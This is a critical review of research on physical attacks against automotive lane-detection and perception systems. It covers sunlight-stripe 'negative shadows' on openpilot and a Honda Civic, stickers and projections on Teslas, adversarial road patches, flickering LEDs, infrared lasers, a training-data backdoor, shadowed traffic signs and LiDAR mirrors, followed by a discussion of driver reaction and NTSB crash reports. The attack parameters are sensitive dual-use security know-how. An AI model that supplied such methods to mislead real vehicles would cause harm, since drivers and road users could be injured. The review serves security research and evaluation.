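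The device was on the end of a pipe that hung by magnets from a wooden panel, and a researcher moved it along by hand, so openpilot could process the images and display lines and a path but couldn't steer. The group writes that the stripes caused openpilot "to drive incorrectly off the line markings" and that this confirmed the simulations. The test confirms only the change in the display, because the researcher controlled where the device went and therefore what the camera recorded next. The group also doesn't explain what speed and steering data the software received without a car.

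The display changed in the same order as in the simulator. openpilot first marked the real lines, then replaced one with the right-hand stripe, and finally took the left-hand stripe as the other boundary and placed the drivable space between the stripes.

The researchers then varied the brightness of the stripes and measured how far the device travelled from its starting point before the first false detection:

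| Light on the stripe | Distance to first false detection |
|---|---|
| 40 lux | 63.5 cm |
| 757 lux | 10.16 cm |

A stripe about 19 times as bright fooled the software 53 cm sooner. This agrees with the tests on still images, in which the three lane detectors rejected more stripes when the contrast was low. The result doesn't give a threshold for real roads, because both light levels are typical of indoor lighting, whereas full sunlight reaches tens of thousands of lux, and because a camera adjusts its exposure to the scene. The contrast between the stripe and the shaded road probably matters more than the light on the stripe alone, but the group doesn't report the light level in the shaded part.

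The model's proportions limit the comparison further. Its width of 45 cm represents 3.6 m, a scale of 1 to 8, but its length of 165 cm represents 50 m, a scale of about 1 to 30. Lengths on the model are therefore almost four times too short for its widths, and angles are too large. The stripes lay at about 5° to the markings, which corresponds to only 1.3° on a full-size road. A car that started in the centre of a 3.6 m lane and followed such a stripe from end to end would move about 45 cm to the side and still be inside the lane.

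The width is also odd because the group calls 3.6 m the width of a typical US street, when that is the usual width of a single lane. If the model had two lanes, as a head-on scenario requires, each would be only 1.8 m wide at full size.

### The field trial

The field trial is the only test in which openpilot steered a real car. The group added it after the 2024 version. The researchers laid out two markings, each 20 m long and 16 cm wide, in a closed area that resembled a street.

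The 2022 Honda Civic started from a point where openpilot marked the real lines correctly. As the car moved forward, openpilot detected the left stripe as a lane boundary, then the right one, and steered between them until the car hit cardboard barriers. The sequence was the same as on the miniature road, except that the left stripe came first and the software controlled the steering.

The markings were 1.6 m apart. A 2022 Civic is about 1.8 m wide without its mirrors, so the car was wider than its lane. Even if centred, it would have extended about 10 cm past the inner edge of each line and covered most of the paint. In the abstract, the group writes that the attack caused the vehicle "to depart its lane", but the vehicle did not fit inside the lane to begin with. The group also describes the layout as having "standard lane dimensions", which is true of the width of the paint but not of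 the space between the lines.

The false lane was even narrower than the real one. If the canopy was level, at most about 1 m of shaded road lay between the stripes, so openpilot steered a car towards a gap little more than half the car's width. A check that the lane was wide enough for the car would have rejected both lanes.

The narrow layout probably made the attack easier. The false lane was about 60% as wide as the real one. On an ordinary 3.6 m lane, the same stripes would enclose less than 30% of the width, and openpilot would have a clear, normally proportioned lane to follow instead. The software may also have handled the unusual road poorly, because its network was trained on recordings of human driving, few of which can include a lane too narrow for the car. The group doesn't report a run on the same markings without the stripes, which would have shown whether openpilot could follow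 them at all beyond the starting point.

The sideways shift is less of a problem for the group's claim. At 6°, even a 12.5 m stripe leads a car 1.3 m to the side. In a 3.6 m lane, a centred Civic that followed it would end up about 40 cm over the line, and the full 18.5 m would put it about a metre over. Similar stripes on an ordinary road would be long enough to take the car out of its lane if openpilot followed them, but the trial doesn't establish that it would.

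The group doesn't state how fast the Civic was going. At 10 mph it would have taken about 4.5 seconds to drive the length of the markings, compared with 1.3 seconds at 35 mph. A slow car can easily turn onto a short, angled stripe, but a fast one may pass it before the steering has moved the car far. The simulations in the 2026 version don't fill this gap, because they all used stripes of at least 25 m. The time a driver would have had to react also depends on the speed.

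The number of runs is also missing, as is any mention of failed attempts. A single success shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it works. If the group drove the course once, even an attack that works only 5% of the time could have produced the same result.

The collision adds little evidence, because the researchers placed the barriers beforehand and don't say how far the barriers were from the real lane. A plot of the car's position over several runs at known speeds, with and without the stripes of sunlight, would show how far the stripes moved the car.

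## False lane lines and shadow attacks made by other means

The Clemson group never tested negative shadows on a carmaker's own software, but other researchers have used stickers and projected light to put false lane lines in front of production cars. Although these tests are dated because the cars ran software from 2020 or earlier, they show that a commercial system has steered by a false line.

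### Stickers and projected lines on production cars

Jing and colleagues, from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Tencent's Keen Security Lab and Pennsylvania State University, attacked a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. They call their attack black-box because they had no prior knowledge of the lane detection module, but they reverse-engineered their own car's firmware to find the camera image and the detected lanes in the car's memory. An attacker would need to do this only once, on a car of the same model as the victim's.

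A search program then looked for marks with the highest score:

score = visibility of the false lane / visibility of the mark

The top line adds up the network's confidence over all the pixels of the false lane, and the bottom line adds up the extra brightness over all the pixels of the mark. On five camera images, the best marks were 1 to 5 cm wide and 93 cm long on average, and raised the brightness by 7 to 28 steps out of 255.

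This Tesla was far more sensitive to short lines than the detectors in the negative shadow study, which rejected stripes 1 or 2 m long. The Clemson group's size limits therefore don't carry over to commercial software. A stripe too short to fool CLRerNet might have fooled the 2018 Autopilot, and newer software could require longer stripes than either.

On a real surface, the car's software mistook white stickers for a lane in both bright and dark conditions. In the driving test, the Tesla approached a crossroads in auto-steer mode at just over 40 km/h. With nobody touching the controls, it followed the false lane 5.1 m to the left and continued in the oncoming lane.

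The location helped the attack. Sato and Chen's 2022 work-in-progress paper, *WIP*, points out that an intersection without lane lines is generally outside the conditions lane centering is designed for. There was also no real line ahead for Autopilot to follow instead of the stickers. In the Clemson group's simulations, the kerb or the real markings always took precedence over a single stripe. The Tesla result therefore doesn't show that Autopilot would have abandoned a clearly marked lane.

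Jing and colleagues write that the 5.1 m swerve took only 0.918 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. A car travelling at 40 km/h in a straight line at 30° to its original course would move 5.1 m sideways in that time, so the figure seems to leave out the time needed to turn. To swerve that far in 0.918 seconds from straight ahead, the car would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. With hard cornering at 4 m/s², the swerve would take about 1.6 seconds.

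Tesla confirmed to the researchers that the attack could change the car's behaviour, but stressed that drivers must pay full attention in auto-steer mode. Tesla did not mention a plan for a fix in its reply.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues attacked driver-assistance systems with projected images they call phantoms. According to the abstract, as quoted by Security Affairs, the systems were a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 and a Mobileye 630 PRO. The phantoms made these systems brake, steer into the oncoming lane or report false road signs. For the lane attack, a drone projected lines onto the road at night. A projected line imitates an ordinary marking, so the attacker needs a projector and darkness but no access to the car's software.

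Of all the tests on production cars, this one most resembles a negative shadow attack. The false line was only light on asphalt, and the Tesla still steered by it. The contrast was probably different, though, because the line was projected onto a dark road rather than a sunlit one. Jing and colleagues also object that a driver can easily notice the projection.

Later evidence from newer hardware does not cover lane lines. In a second version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) included a Tesla with hardware 3, but they studied objects and road signs that appear for a few milliseconds. A false lane line has to stay in view long enough to steer the car. Jing and colleagues said they would check whether Tesla adopted a countermeasure, but it is still unclear whether current Autopilot software would follow their stickers. More recent attacks on lane detection mostly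 target public detectors or openpilot.

### The dirty road patch

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed a road patch that looks like dirt but misleads openpilot. In this white-box attack, they calculated a pattern of greys and limited how much of the patch it could cover. Each steering error changes the next camera image, so they had to optimise the pattern over a series of frames.

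The attack in their preliminary version, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), drove the car over the lane boundary in as little as 1.3 seconds. The project presentation *SecureNN* reports a success rate above 97.5% in under a second for the final version. The simulated car crashed in every collision test, even with automatic emergency braking.

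These rates are higher than the negative shadow's, but the patch is much harder to deploy. Sato and Chen give its size as 5.4 m by 36 m, which is wider than a traffic lane. An attacker would have to lay it on the road, while the negative shadow's occluder can stand on private land.

In slides for the 2021 paper, the researchers describe openpilot as representative of production systems, citing a magazine comparison in which it performed about as well as Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. The comparison is weak evidence that a patch or a stripe designed for openpilot would mislead the other two, because systems that drive equally well on ordinary roads can still make different mistakes on an unusual image.

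A later study, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), notes that only some patches cause a wrong prediction that leads to unsafe driving. Its researchers therefore inserted the errors directly into the network's output, using values from earlier work, instead of retesting the patch. This tests how a car responds to a given error, but not whether a patch would still cause it.

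### Drawn lines on four types of detector

Sato and Chen compared the dirty road patch with a simpler attack, a white line drawn on the road. They tested four detectors of different types: anchor-based, segmentation, curve-fitting and row-wise classification, which picks the position of each line in every row of the image.

One test used 20 recorded motorway drives, each attacked to the left and to the right, for a total of 40 scenarios. A program altered the recorded frames to match the simulated car's position, and the steering code from openpilot 0.7.0 followed the midline between the detected lines. An attack counted as a success if it moved the car more than 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, enough to touch the lane line.

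| Detector | Type | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 20% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| UltraFast | Row-wise | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

The "no attack" column shows how often the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path. The attack columns instead measure distance from the simulated car's own path without the attack, so subtracting the "no attack" column from them doesn't give the attack's true effect. But a set-up that strays in up to 30% of normal scenarios is a rough model of a production car.

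This experiment partly fills a gap in the negative shadow study, which never tested a car that steers by detected lane lines. In Sato and Chen's simulations, a single drawn line often sent such a car off course, whereas openpilot 0.9.5 ignored single stripes. Some of the difference comes from how the studies defined success, since touching the line is a smaller error than leaving the lane.

Sato and Chen also tested whether a line designed to mislead one detector misleads another, which the Clemson group did not report for its stripes. In this test, they counted a shift to either side as a success. Across the 12 pairs of different detectors, the drawn line succeeded in 48% to 90% of scenarios, averaging 74%. This was only slightly below the 77% average for lines tested on the detector they were designed for.

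A low success rate can be misleading. Lines designed using PolyLaneNet succeeded against it in only 48% of scenarios, but lines designed using the other three models succeeded against it in 63% to 90%, so the search had failed to find the best lines for PolyLaneNet.

These results support the Clemson group's view that an attacker can design stripes using public detectors and then use them against an unfamiliar one. However, all four detectors were trained on the same motorway images, TuSimple, which probably made their mistakes more alike. The transfer rate could be lower for a carmaker's detector, which is trained on the company's own data. The simulated lines also imitated white paint and lacked the blur and changing contrast of sunlight.

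Sato and Chen suggest that Tesla, with segmentation, and comma.ai, with curve-fitting, had chosen fairly resistant types of detector. Their experiment tested only one detector of each type, so it can't separate the effect of the type from that of the individual network. In the negative shadow study, TwinLiteNet misidentified the most stripes as lane lines even though it is a segmentation network. The point about comma.ai is also out of date, because later versions of its openpilot software no longer steer by lane lines.

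### Flickering light, infrared and poisoned training data

*AdvLIM-LD* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an LED that flickers too fast for people to see. Many cameras read an image row by row, so the light brightens some rows and leaves others dark. The resulting bands disrupt the features a lane detector relies on.

In digital tests on four types of detector, the attack reduced average accuracy by 74.64%. The loss was 55.37% when the researchers designed the bands on one type of detector and tested them on another. In physical tests, the detectors used to design the bands lost more than 80% of their accuracy. These figures all measure failures to find the real lanes. Using a negative shadow to produce a false lane in a particular place is harder. The abstract reports no test on a moving car.

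In *Weaponizing Infrared Against Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, Ju, Woo and colleagues (2025) used an infrared laser to project false lane lines that people can't see but a camera without an infrared filter can. They either extended a real line or added a false one between two real lines. LaneNet detected the false lines as real on simulated roads, and both LaneNet and LaneATT did so on miniature tracks. The two-page conference poster gives no success rates, and the researchers list tests on actual vehicles as future work.

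Other attackers could interfere with a detector before it reaches the car. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes altering training images so that LaneATT makes errors when certain traffic cones are in view. The attack worked on 57% of 100 photographs from closed roads, and on 45% to 49% after the researchers added rain, blur or obstructions. It requires access to the training data, which someone casting a shadow from a front yard wouldn't have.

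None of these three attacks shows how a complete driving system would respond. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused detection errors more than 70% of the time but did not affect the driving once tracking, planning and control were included.

The table compares the main lane attacks by the access they require and the most realistic test their designers report.

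| Study | False signal | Access required | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajer Ansari and colleagues (negative shadow) | Sunlight | Outputs of public detectors; trials on openpilot | openpilot steering a Honda Civic |
| Jing and colleagues | Stickers | Opened firmware of the same car model | Tesla steering itself |
| Nassi and colleagues | Projected lines | A projector and a dark road | Tesla steering itself |
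| Sato and colleagues | Printed patch | Full knowledge of the model | Simulator and a physical demonstration |
| Sato and Chen | Drawn lines | Outputs of a detector | Simulated drives on recorded video |
| Jiang and colleagues | Flickering LED | A detector to design the bands on | Physical test of detectors |
| Ju and colleagues | Infrared laser | A camera without an infrared filter | Miniature track |

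### Dark shapes on traffic signs

Shadows can also mislead software that reads traffic signs. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) cast dark triangles onto signs. Their program darkened a triangle in a sign's image and moved its corners until the software misread the sign. They set the darkness using the average ratio of lightness between shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of images in a US collection and 90.47% in a German one. With much fainter shadows, the rates fell to 73% and 67%.

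The researchers also shaded a real 25 mph sign with cardboard and filmed it while moving closer. The software misread the sign in all 220 frames and took it for a 35 mph sign in about 96% of them. The researchers used only one sign in this test. They marked its position in each frame by hand, so they didn't test whether a car would detect it.

In their simulation of the moving sun, with the cardboard fixed one metre from the sign, the software misread eight different signs for periods of dozens of seconds to several minutes. A negative shadow could drift out of position sooner, because its occluder is several metres from the road.

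Some of the Clemson researchers extended the attack to image sequences in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025). They applied one shadow shape to 30 successive images of a sign as a car approached. With triangular shadows, 84.2% of sequences had at least 17 misread images, but only 52.3% had at least 29. Four-sided shadows were slightly more effective, at 87.5% and 56.9%.

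This test was entirely digital. The researchers cropped every image to the sign and resized it, then enlarged the shadow from frame to frame to imitate a car approaching the sign. This is questionable because a real shadow would cover the same part of the sign at every distance, so it should have stayed the same size in the cropped images. The published rates may therefore not apply to a fixed shadow outdoors.

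Sign-reading software assigns each picture of a sign one label from a fixed list. A triangular shadow on the sign hides or weakens some of the details that support the correct label, and the attack succeeds if any other label scores higher. The shadow doesn't have to look like anything in particular. A bright stripe on the road (a negative shadow), however, has to look enough like a lane line for the detector to mark one where none exists, and it must lie where it can change the car's path. High success rates on signs therefore don't predict how often a stripe would work.

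### Missing LiDAR points

LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. This produces a cloud of points, with an empty area behind each object that blocks the laser. Researchers call this area a shadow, but it is unrelated to sunlight.

In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created such an empty area by laying a flat mirror sheet on the road. The mirror reflected the pulses away from the sensor, and the software detected a car that wasn't there. This would probably cause sudden braking rather than a wrong steering path.

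In the physical test, a stationary sensor recorded 50 frames at each of five distances. The detector PointPillars detected a false car in every frame at 10 m and in 98% at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. Another detector, SECOND-IoU, detected one in 98% of frames at 10 m, none at 15 m and 12% at 20 m. A car at 35 mph travels from 20 m to 5 m away in just under a second, so the false car might appear only briefly.

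The researchers traced the error to the training data. In KITTI, a widely used dataset, people had labelled hidden cars even where the LiDAR recorded few or no points. About 10% of the labelled cars had ten points or fewer, so a detector could learn to associate a car with an empty area. The attack failed on versions of PointPillars trained on the nuScenes and Lyft datasets, which label only objects with LiDAR points. It also became much weaker when the researchers relabelled KITTI under a similar rule and retrained the detector.

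That experiment identifies a cause more directly than the Clemson group's contrast test, but the cause applies only to LiDAR. LiDAR supplies its own light, so a canopy's shade on the road doesn't create an empty area in the point cloud, and a stripe of sunlight doesn't fill one.

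## Whether the driver can notice and correct the error

A driver can override the steering of a Level 1 or Level 2 car at any moment, so a negative shadow causes harm only if the driver reacts too late or not at all. The Clemson group argues that this is likely because the stripes look like ordinary sunlight and a fast car leaves its lane before the driver can react. To support this, the group showed videos of the stripes to 60 people and compared the timing of its simulated attacks with an assumed reaction time. It didn't test how anyone responds when a car starts to leave its lane.

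### The hazards and the speed of impact

The group's current threat model covers oncoming traffic (including bicycles) and pedestrians or objects beside the road. The 2024 version also listed barriers that divide the traffic. The group reports no simulated collision with a person.

Speed affects how severe each outcome is. A car's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so it is about three times as high at 60 mph as at 35 mph, and 36 times as high as at 10 mph. The group counts every successful attack equally and doesn't report impact speeds, so its success rates don't measure injuries.

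How severe a crash is also depends on the angle of impact. A car drifting at 6° to the road at 60 mph moves sideways across it at only about 6 mph, so it may scrape along a kerb or a parallel barrier. But it would hit a bus stop, the blunt end of a barrier or an oncoming car at nearly full speed.

### How much time the driver has

The longest stripes in the current simulations are 35 m long, and a car at 60 mph covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds. The group assumes that drivers using lane centering may need more than 2.5 seconds on average to react, a figure it takes from the dirty road patch study.

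The danger depends on how far the car has moved sideways, so the time it spends beside the stripe is only a rough guide. The last two columns of the table estimate this movement for a car 1.8 m wide that starts in the centre of a 3.6 m lane. The estimates assume that the car turns with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² until it points 6° away from the direction of the road, the angle of the stripes in the field trial, and then continues straight.

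| Speed | Time to cover 35 m | Distance covered in 2.5 s | Car touches the lane line after | Car has left the lane after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 7.8 s | 11 m | 2.0 s | 5.9 s |
| 20 mph | 3.9 s | 22 m | 1.2 s | 3.1 s |
| 35 mph | 2.2 s | 39 m | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |
| 60 mph | 1.3 s | 67 m | 0.9 s | 1.7 s |

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would be too late to keep the car off the lane line at any of these speeds. The driver could still act before the whole car was in the next lane at 10 or 20 mph, but not at 35 or 60 mph.

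The driver also needs time to stop the drift. At 60 mph, a car heading 6° away from the lane direction moves sideways at 2.8 m/s. Even hard steering, at 4 m/s², takes 0.7 seconds to stop that movement, and the car drifts another metre in that time.

However, 2.5 seconds is a doubtful cut-off. If it is an average, many drivers react faster and many more slowly, so having 2.4 or 2.6 seconds doesn't determine whether a driver will crash. The group also fails to separate the time a driver needs to react from the time available. It writes that the driver must take over within 2.5 seconds because the average reaction time may exceed 2.5 seconds. The "reaction time" in its results is actually the time available, which it calculated from the distance between the start of the deviation and the scenario's end point, such as the bus stop.

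The 2024 version of *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* gives six examples. The last column shows how far the car would travel in the reported time.

| Scenario | Speed | Stripe length | Reported time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed left turn | 35 mph | 40 m | 0.98 s | 15 m |
| Missed left turn | 60 mph | 40 m | 0.42 s | 11 m |
| Collision with oncoming car | 60 mph | 30 m | 0.55 s | 15 m |
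| Collision with oncoming car | 60 mph | 60 m | 1.364 s | 37 m |
| Departure towards bus stop | 35 mph | 50 m | 1.59 s | 25 m |
| Departure towards bus stop | 35 mph | 70 m | 2.23 s | 35 m |

All six times are below 2.5 seconds, but the 0.55-second time is a poor example because the simulated attack failed at that speed and stripe length.

Three of the six reported times (0.55, 1.59 and 2.23 seconds) equal the time a car needs to cover half the stated stripe length, rounded down to two decimal places. The other three don't fit this pattern. The matches suggest that the group calculated those three times from stripes half as long as labeled. If so, the shorter lengths in the 2026 version may just be corrected labels.

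The examples also contradict a claim in the 2026 version, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, that longer stripes give the driver less time to respond. At 60 mph, lengthening the stripe from 30 m to 60 m increased that time from 0.55 to 1.364 seconds.

The attack succeeded in 60 of the 105 combinations of scenario, speed and stripe length in the 2024 simulations. According to the group's combined results, the driver had 2.5 seconds or less to react in 40 of the 60. Those 40 were all 25 successes at 35 and 60 mph and 15 of the 25 at 15 and 20 mph. None of the ten successes at 10 mph left the driver so little time. This pattern makes sense, but the separate table of reaction times doesn't match it. That table has the same ticks and crosses as the table of attack outcomes in 101 of 105 places, so it may contain a copying error.

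The 2026 version also contradicts itself. According to the caption of its combined table, green marks the settings where the attack succeeds and the driver has enough time to react. According to the legend under the same table, the marked settings have a reaction time of 2.5 seconds or less, which is too little time to react by the group's own rule. The legend agrees with the 2024 version, so the caption is probably wrong, but a reader who relied on the caption would mistake the most dangerous settings for the safest.

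### Reacting without a warning

Most takeover research measures time from a warning, so it gives little direct help with these numbers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover studies, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A car that follows a negative shadow makes no request, because its software has detected what looks like a good lane. The driver must first notice that something is wrong, which adds to any takeover time measured from an alarm.

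Researchers call this kind of error a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on silent failures in Level 2 driving. When lane keeping failed without a warning, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed from their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later and took over less well than in manual driving. These results support the group's view that 2.5 seconds may be too short for a distracted driver, but they don't show how long a driver would take to correct a car that follows a false lane.

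Drivers of production cars regularly rely on lane keeping while it gives no warning. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined driving logs for "silent seconds", in which the lane keeping status gave no warning. The driver was in control in 78% of them, often during sharp turns. In the other 22%, which amounted to 48 seconds per hour of driving, the driver left lane keeping to the system. This figure does not measure how often cars left their lanes.

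Drivers' reactions are easy to overestimate. In the same logs, drivers at first appeared to respond four to five times more often after silent seconds, but most of that difference came from ordinary steering through bends. A study of negative shadows would have to separate such steering from real corrections.

### The video study

The group used videos made in the CARLA simulator to test how conspicuous the stripes are. The videos show a long, straight road without traffic, pedestrians, bright lights or highly reflective objects. The researchers made versions with and without stripes for both a clear day and a bright overcast day with wet ground. The two stripes are on the right-hand side of the road, next to the real markings and parallel to them.

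The researchers told participants that the study was about driving videos in different weather. Participants pressed the space bar when anything seemed abnormal and again when it seemed to be over, and a program recorded the times. The researchers revealed the real purpose afterwards and excluded anyone who had already worked it out.

While the stripes were present, viewers reported nothing abnormal in 85% of attack trials on the wet road and 80% on the clear day (the missed detection rate). In the clear control video, which had no stripes, viewers reported nothing in 86% of trials. The group doesn't give the corresponding figure for the wet control video.

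The other results need to be compared with the control, which had no stripes. On the clear day, viewers pressed the key in 20% of trials with stripes and 14% without. If all 60 participants watched each video once, that is about 12 people with stripes and eight without. The difference of six percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the stripes may have made no difference or may have prompted almost one viewer in five to press the key.

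Signal detection theory, a standard method for such tests, separates the ability to detect something from a general reluctance to respond. It uses the measure

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. With a hit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 14%, *d*′ is −0.84 + 1.08, or 0.24. Someone who pressed at random would score 0, and someone who detected half of the stripes with the same false alarm rate would score 1.08. The viewers were therefore poor at telling the two videos apart, but they also rarely pressed the key for any reason, which raises the missed detection rate.

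This calculation probably slightly underestimates the viewers' performance. In the attack videos, a key press counted only if it came while the stripes were present, but in the control video a press at any time counted as an alert. If the control presses had been counted over an equally short period, the false alarm rate would probably have been lower and *d*′ higher.

### The 83.6% figure

The group's abstract states that 83.6% of participants failed to detect the stripes. The mean of the two attack results is only 82.5%. If the control result is included, the mean is

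(85 + 80 + 86) / 3 = 83.67

which becomes 83.6 when cut off after one decimal place. The group doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure, so this is an inference. The match is close, though, and the group seems to have rounded down its reaction times in the same way. An average of the attack trials alone could reach 83.6% only if about 72% of them used the wet road, which would be odd if every participant watched both videos.

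If the inference is right, the headline figure includes trials with no attack. Including them changes the figure by only about one point, but it combines errors with correct responses, because reporting nothing is a mistake only when the stripes are present.

The mistake may come from the group's 2024 definition of the missed detection rate, which was the share of times that participants failed to detect an attack "or misidentified normal conditions as an attack". By that definition, a rate of 86% in the control video would mean that most viewers raised a false alarm on an ordinary road. In the 2026 version, the group corrects this by reporting the control figure separately as a "no-alert rate", but keeps the headline figure of 83.6%.

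### What kind of driver the videos represent

Of the participants, 88% were under 28 and 80% were men. All had driving licences, but half had no experience of automated vehicles. The 2026 version groups the other half under "somewhat", while the 2024 table separates them into 7% who had used such vehicles very often, 20% who answered "somewhat" and 23% who answered "rarely". The results may not apply to older drivers or to people who use lane centering every day and know how it normally behaves.

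The car in the videos moved at only 2.2 to 3.3 m/s (5 to 7 mph), so a viewer would have around ten seconds to look at a 25 m stripe, compared with less than a second at 60 mph. The viewers also saw an empty road and had instructions to look for anything abnormal. In these respects, the attack was probably easier to notice in the test than it would be for a driver at the end of a long commute.

Other choices in the study favoured the attack. The group excluded people who guessed the study's purpose but doesn't state how many. Some may have guessed it because they noticed the stripes, so excluding them would remove successful detections from the data. The stripes also ran parallel to the real markings, whereas those in the field trial lay at about 6° and might look stranger.

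The 80% from the clear day is more relevant than the wet-road result, which is hard to apply outdoors. An overcast sky lights the road from every direction, so a canopy can't cast two sharp, bright stripes. The group's sunlight analysis excludes periods without enough direct sun. If the simulator drew strong stripes under cloud, the scene was unrealistic. If it drew faint ones, viewers might have missed them because there was little to see, and a lane detector would also have been less likely to detect them as lane lines.

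The program also recorded when each person pressed the key, but neither version of the study reports how long viewers took to respond after the stripes appeared. Those times could have shown whether the viewers who noticed the stripes did so early enough for a driver to correct the error.

### Noticing the stripe and noticing the drift

A driver who notices that the car is heading for the wrong place can stop the attack, even without noticing the stripes. The real lane markings are still visible, so the driver can see the car's position between them change, and one with hands on the wheel can feel it turn.

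The video study couldn't measure whether drivers would notice and correct the error. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the car using the simulator's own map of the road, so the stripes didn't affect its course, and participants watched it drive normally past a pattern of light. Someone who took the stripes for sunlight was right to see no danger in that video, but the same person might grab the wheel if the car turned towards the oncoming lane.

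The missed detection rate of 83.6% measures how often the stripes would fail to put a driver on guard. The rate that matters for a crash is how often a driver fails to correct a car that is already drifting, and the group has no estimate of it. It would therefore be wrong to multiply 83.6% by the simulated success rate of 93.33% and conclude that the attack would defeat both car and driver in 78% of cases.

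In the field trial, the Civic was meant to reach the cardboard barriers, so the absence of a correction shows nothing about how an ordinary driver would behave.

Researchers could put people in a driving simulator with a working steering wheel, let the car follow the stripes without warning, and record when each person first corrected it and how far it had moved by then. A second group could experience the same steering error without the stripes. Comparing the groups would show whether the stripes make drivers slower to respond, perhaps because drivers also see the false lane and think the car is centred in it.

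### The Mountain View crash

Even without an attacker, a lane centering error and an inattentive driver led to a fatal crash in California in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was driving south through Mountain View on Autopilot, at about 65 mph and about 25 m behind another car. An exit lane split off to the left ahead. A triangle of pavement closed to traffic, called a gore, separated the exit from the main lanes. It was bounded by white lines and ended at a concrete barrier with a crushable cushion, called a crash attenuator, in front.

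The car's recorded data give the sequence:

- 5.9 seconds before impact, about 170 m from the attenuator, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left and the car moved into the gore.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, the car no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph.
- The car hit the attenuator at 71 mph. It had given no collision warning and no alert about leaving its lane, and neither the driver nor the automatic emergency braking had applied the brakes.

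The driver died of his injuries. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot.

The investigators couldn't establish exactly why Autopilot steered left. The line on the right side of the gore was worn and faded where the car crossed it, though the lines were still clearly visible to a human eye. Tesla's engineers suggested that the system had briefly lost its prediction of the lane, had found a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. If it followed that line, the error resembles the one in the negative shadow study, where a car follows two bright lines that don't mark its lane. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of the car's direction, but the investigators couldn't determine whether it affected the software.

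The driver had more than twice the 2.5 seconds that the Clemson group uses as its limit, so the group's method would count this as a case in which a driver could react in time. The view ahead was clear, with two traffic cones and a fallen barricade near the attenuator, and a small turn of the wheel or pressure on the brake might have been enough. But the driver wasn't watching, so the available time made no difference.

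The crash also shows how much severity depends on what the car hits. A Toyota Prius travelling at more than 75 mph had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier, and nobody had repaired it. The attenuator had reduced the force on the Prius by slowing it over a longer time. NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. The average deceleration in a crash is *v*²/2*s*, where *v* is the speed at impact and *s* is the stopping distance. At 60 mph, it is about 37 times the acceleration of gravity over 1 m, but only about 7 times over 5 m.

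Investigators studied this one crash because it was fatal. It doesn't show how often drivers fail to correct a lane error, because drivers who take the wheel in time seldom appear in accident reports.

### How cars check that the driver is watching

The 2018 Tesla monitored the driver's attention by measuring torque, the small turning force a hand applies to the steering wheel. In the last minute before the crash, it detected no torque 43% of the time but gave no warning. At the time, the system allowed drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes in some motorway conditions.

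NTSB called steering-wheel torque an ineffective measure because driving is mainly a visual task, and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. In the *Silence Is Not Assurance* logs, drivers applied clearly more torque when they were steering than when Toyota's lane keeping function was, with medians of 135 and 30 in the log's raw units. Torque can therefore help show whether the driver or the car is steering, but not whether a driver who has left the steering to the car is watching the road.

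Hands-off-wheel alerts also come too late for this kind of error. Tesla shortened the delays after the crash, but when the NTSB published its report, the first visual alert still came after 60 seconds at 25 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. European rules required a visual warning within 15 seconds. A car at 60 mph passes a 35 m stripe in 1.3 seconds, so an alert helps only if it brings the driver's attention back before the car reaches the stripe.

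Tesla added an alert that immediately warns drivers if their hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines or finds neither a valid lane nor a car ahead. A negative shadow might not trigger this alert, because the attack works by giving the software a lane that looks valid.

More recent crashes suggest that monitoring is still inadequate. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, published in 2026, covers two fatal collisions, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at motorway speed on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and the monitoring systems let drivers look away from the road undetected.

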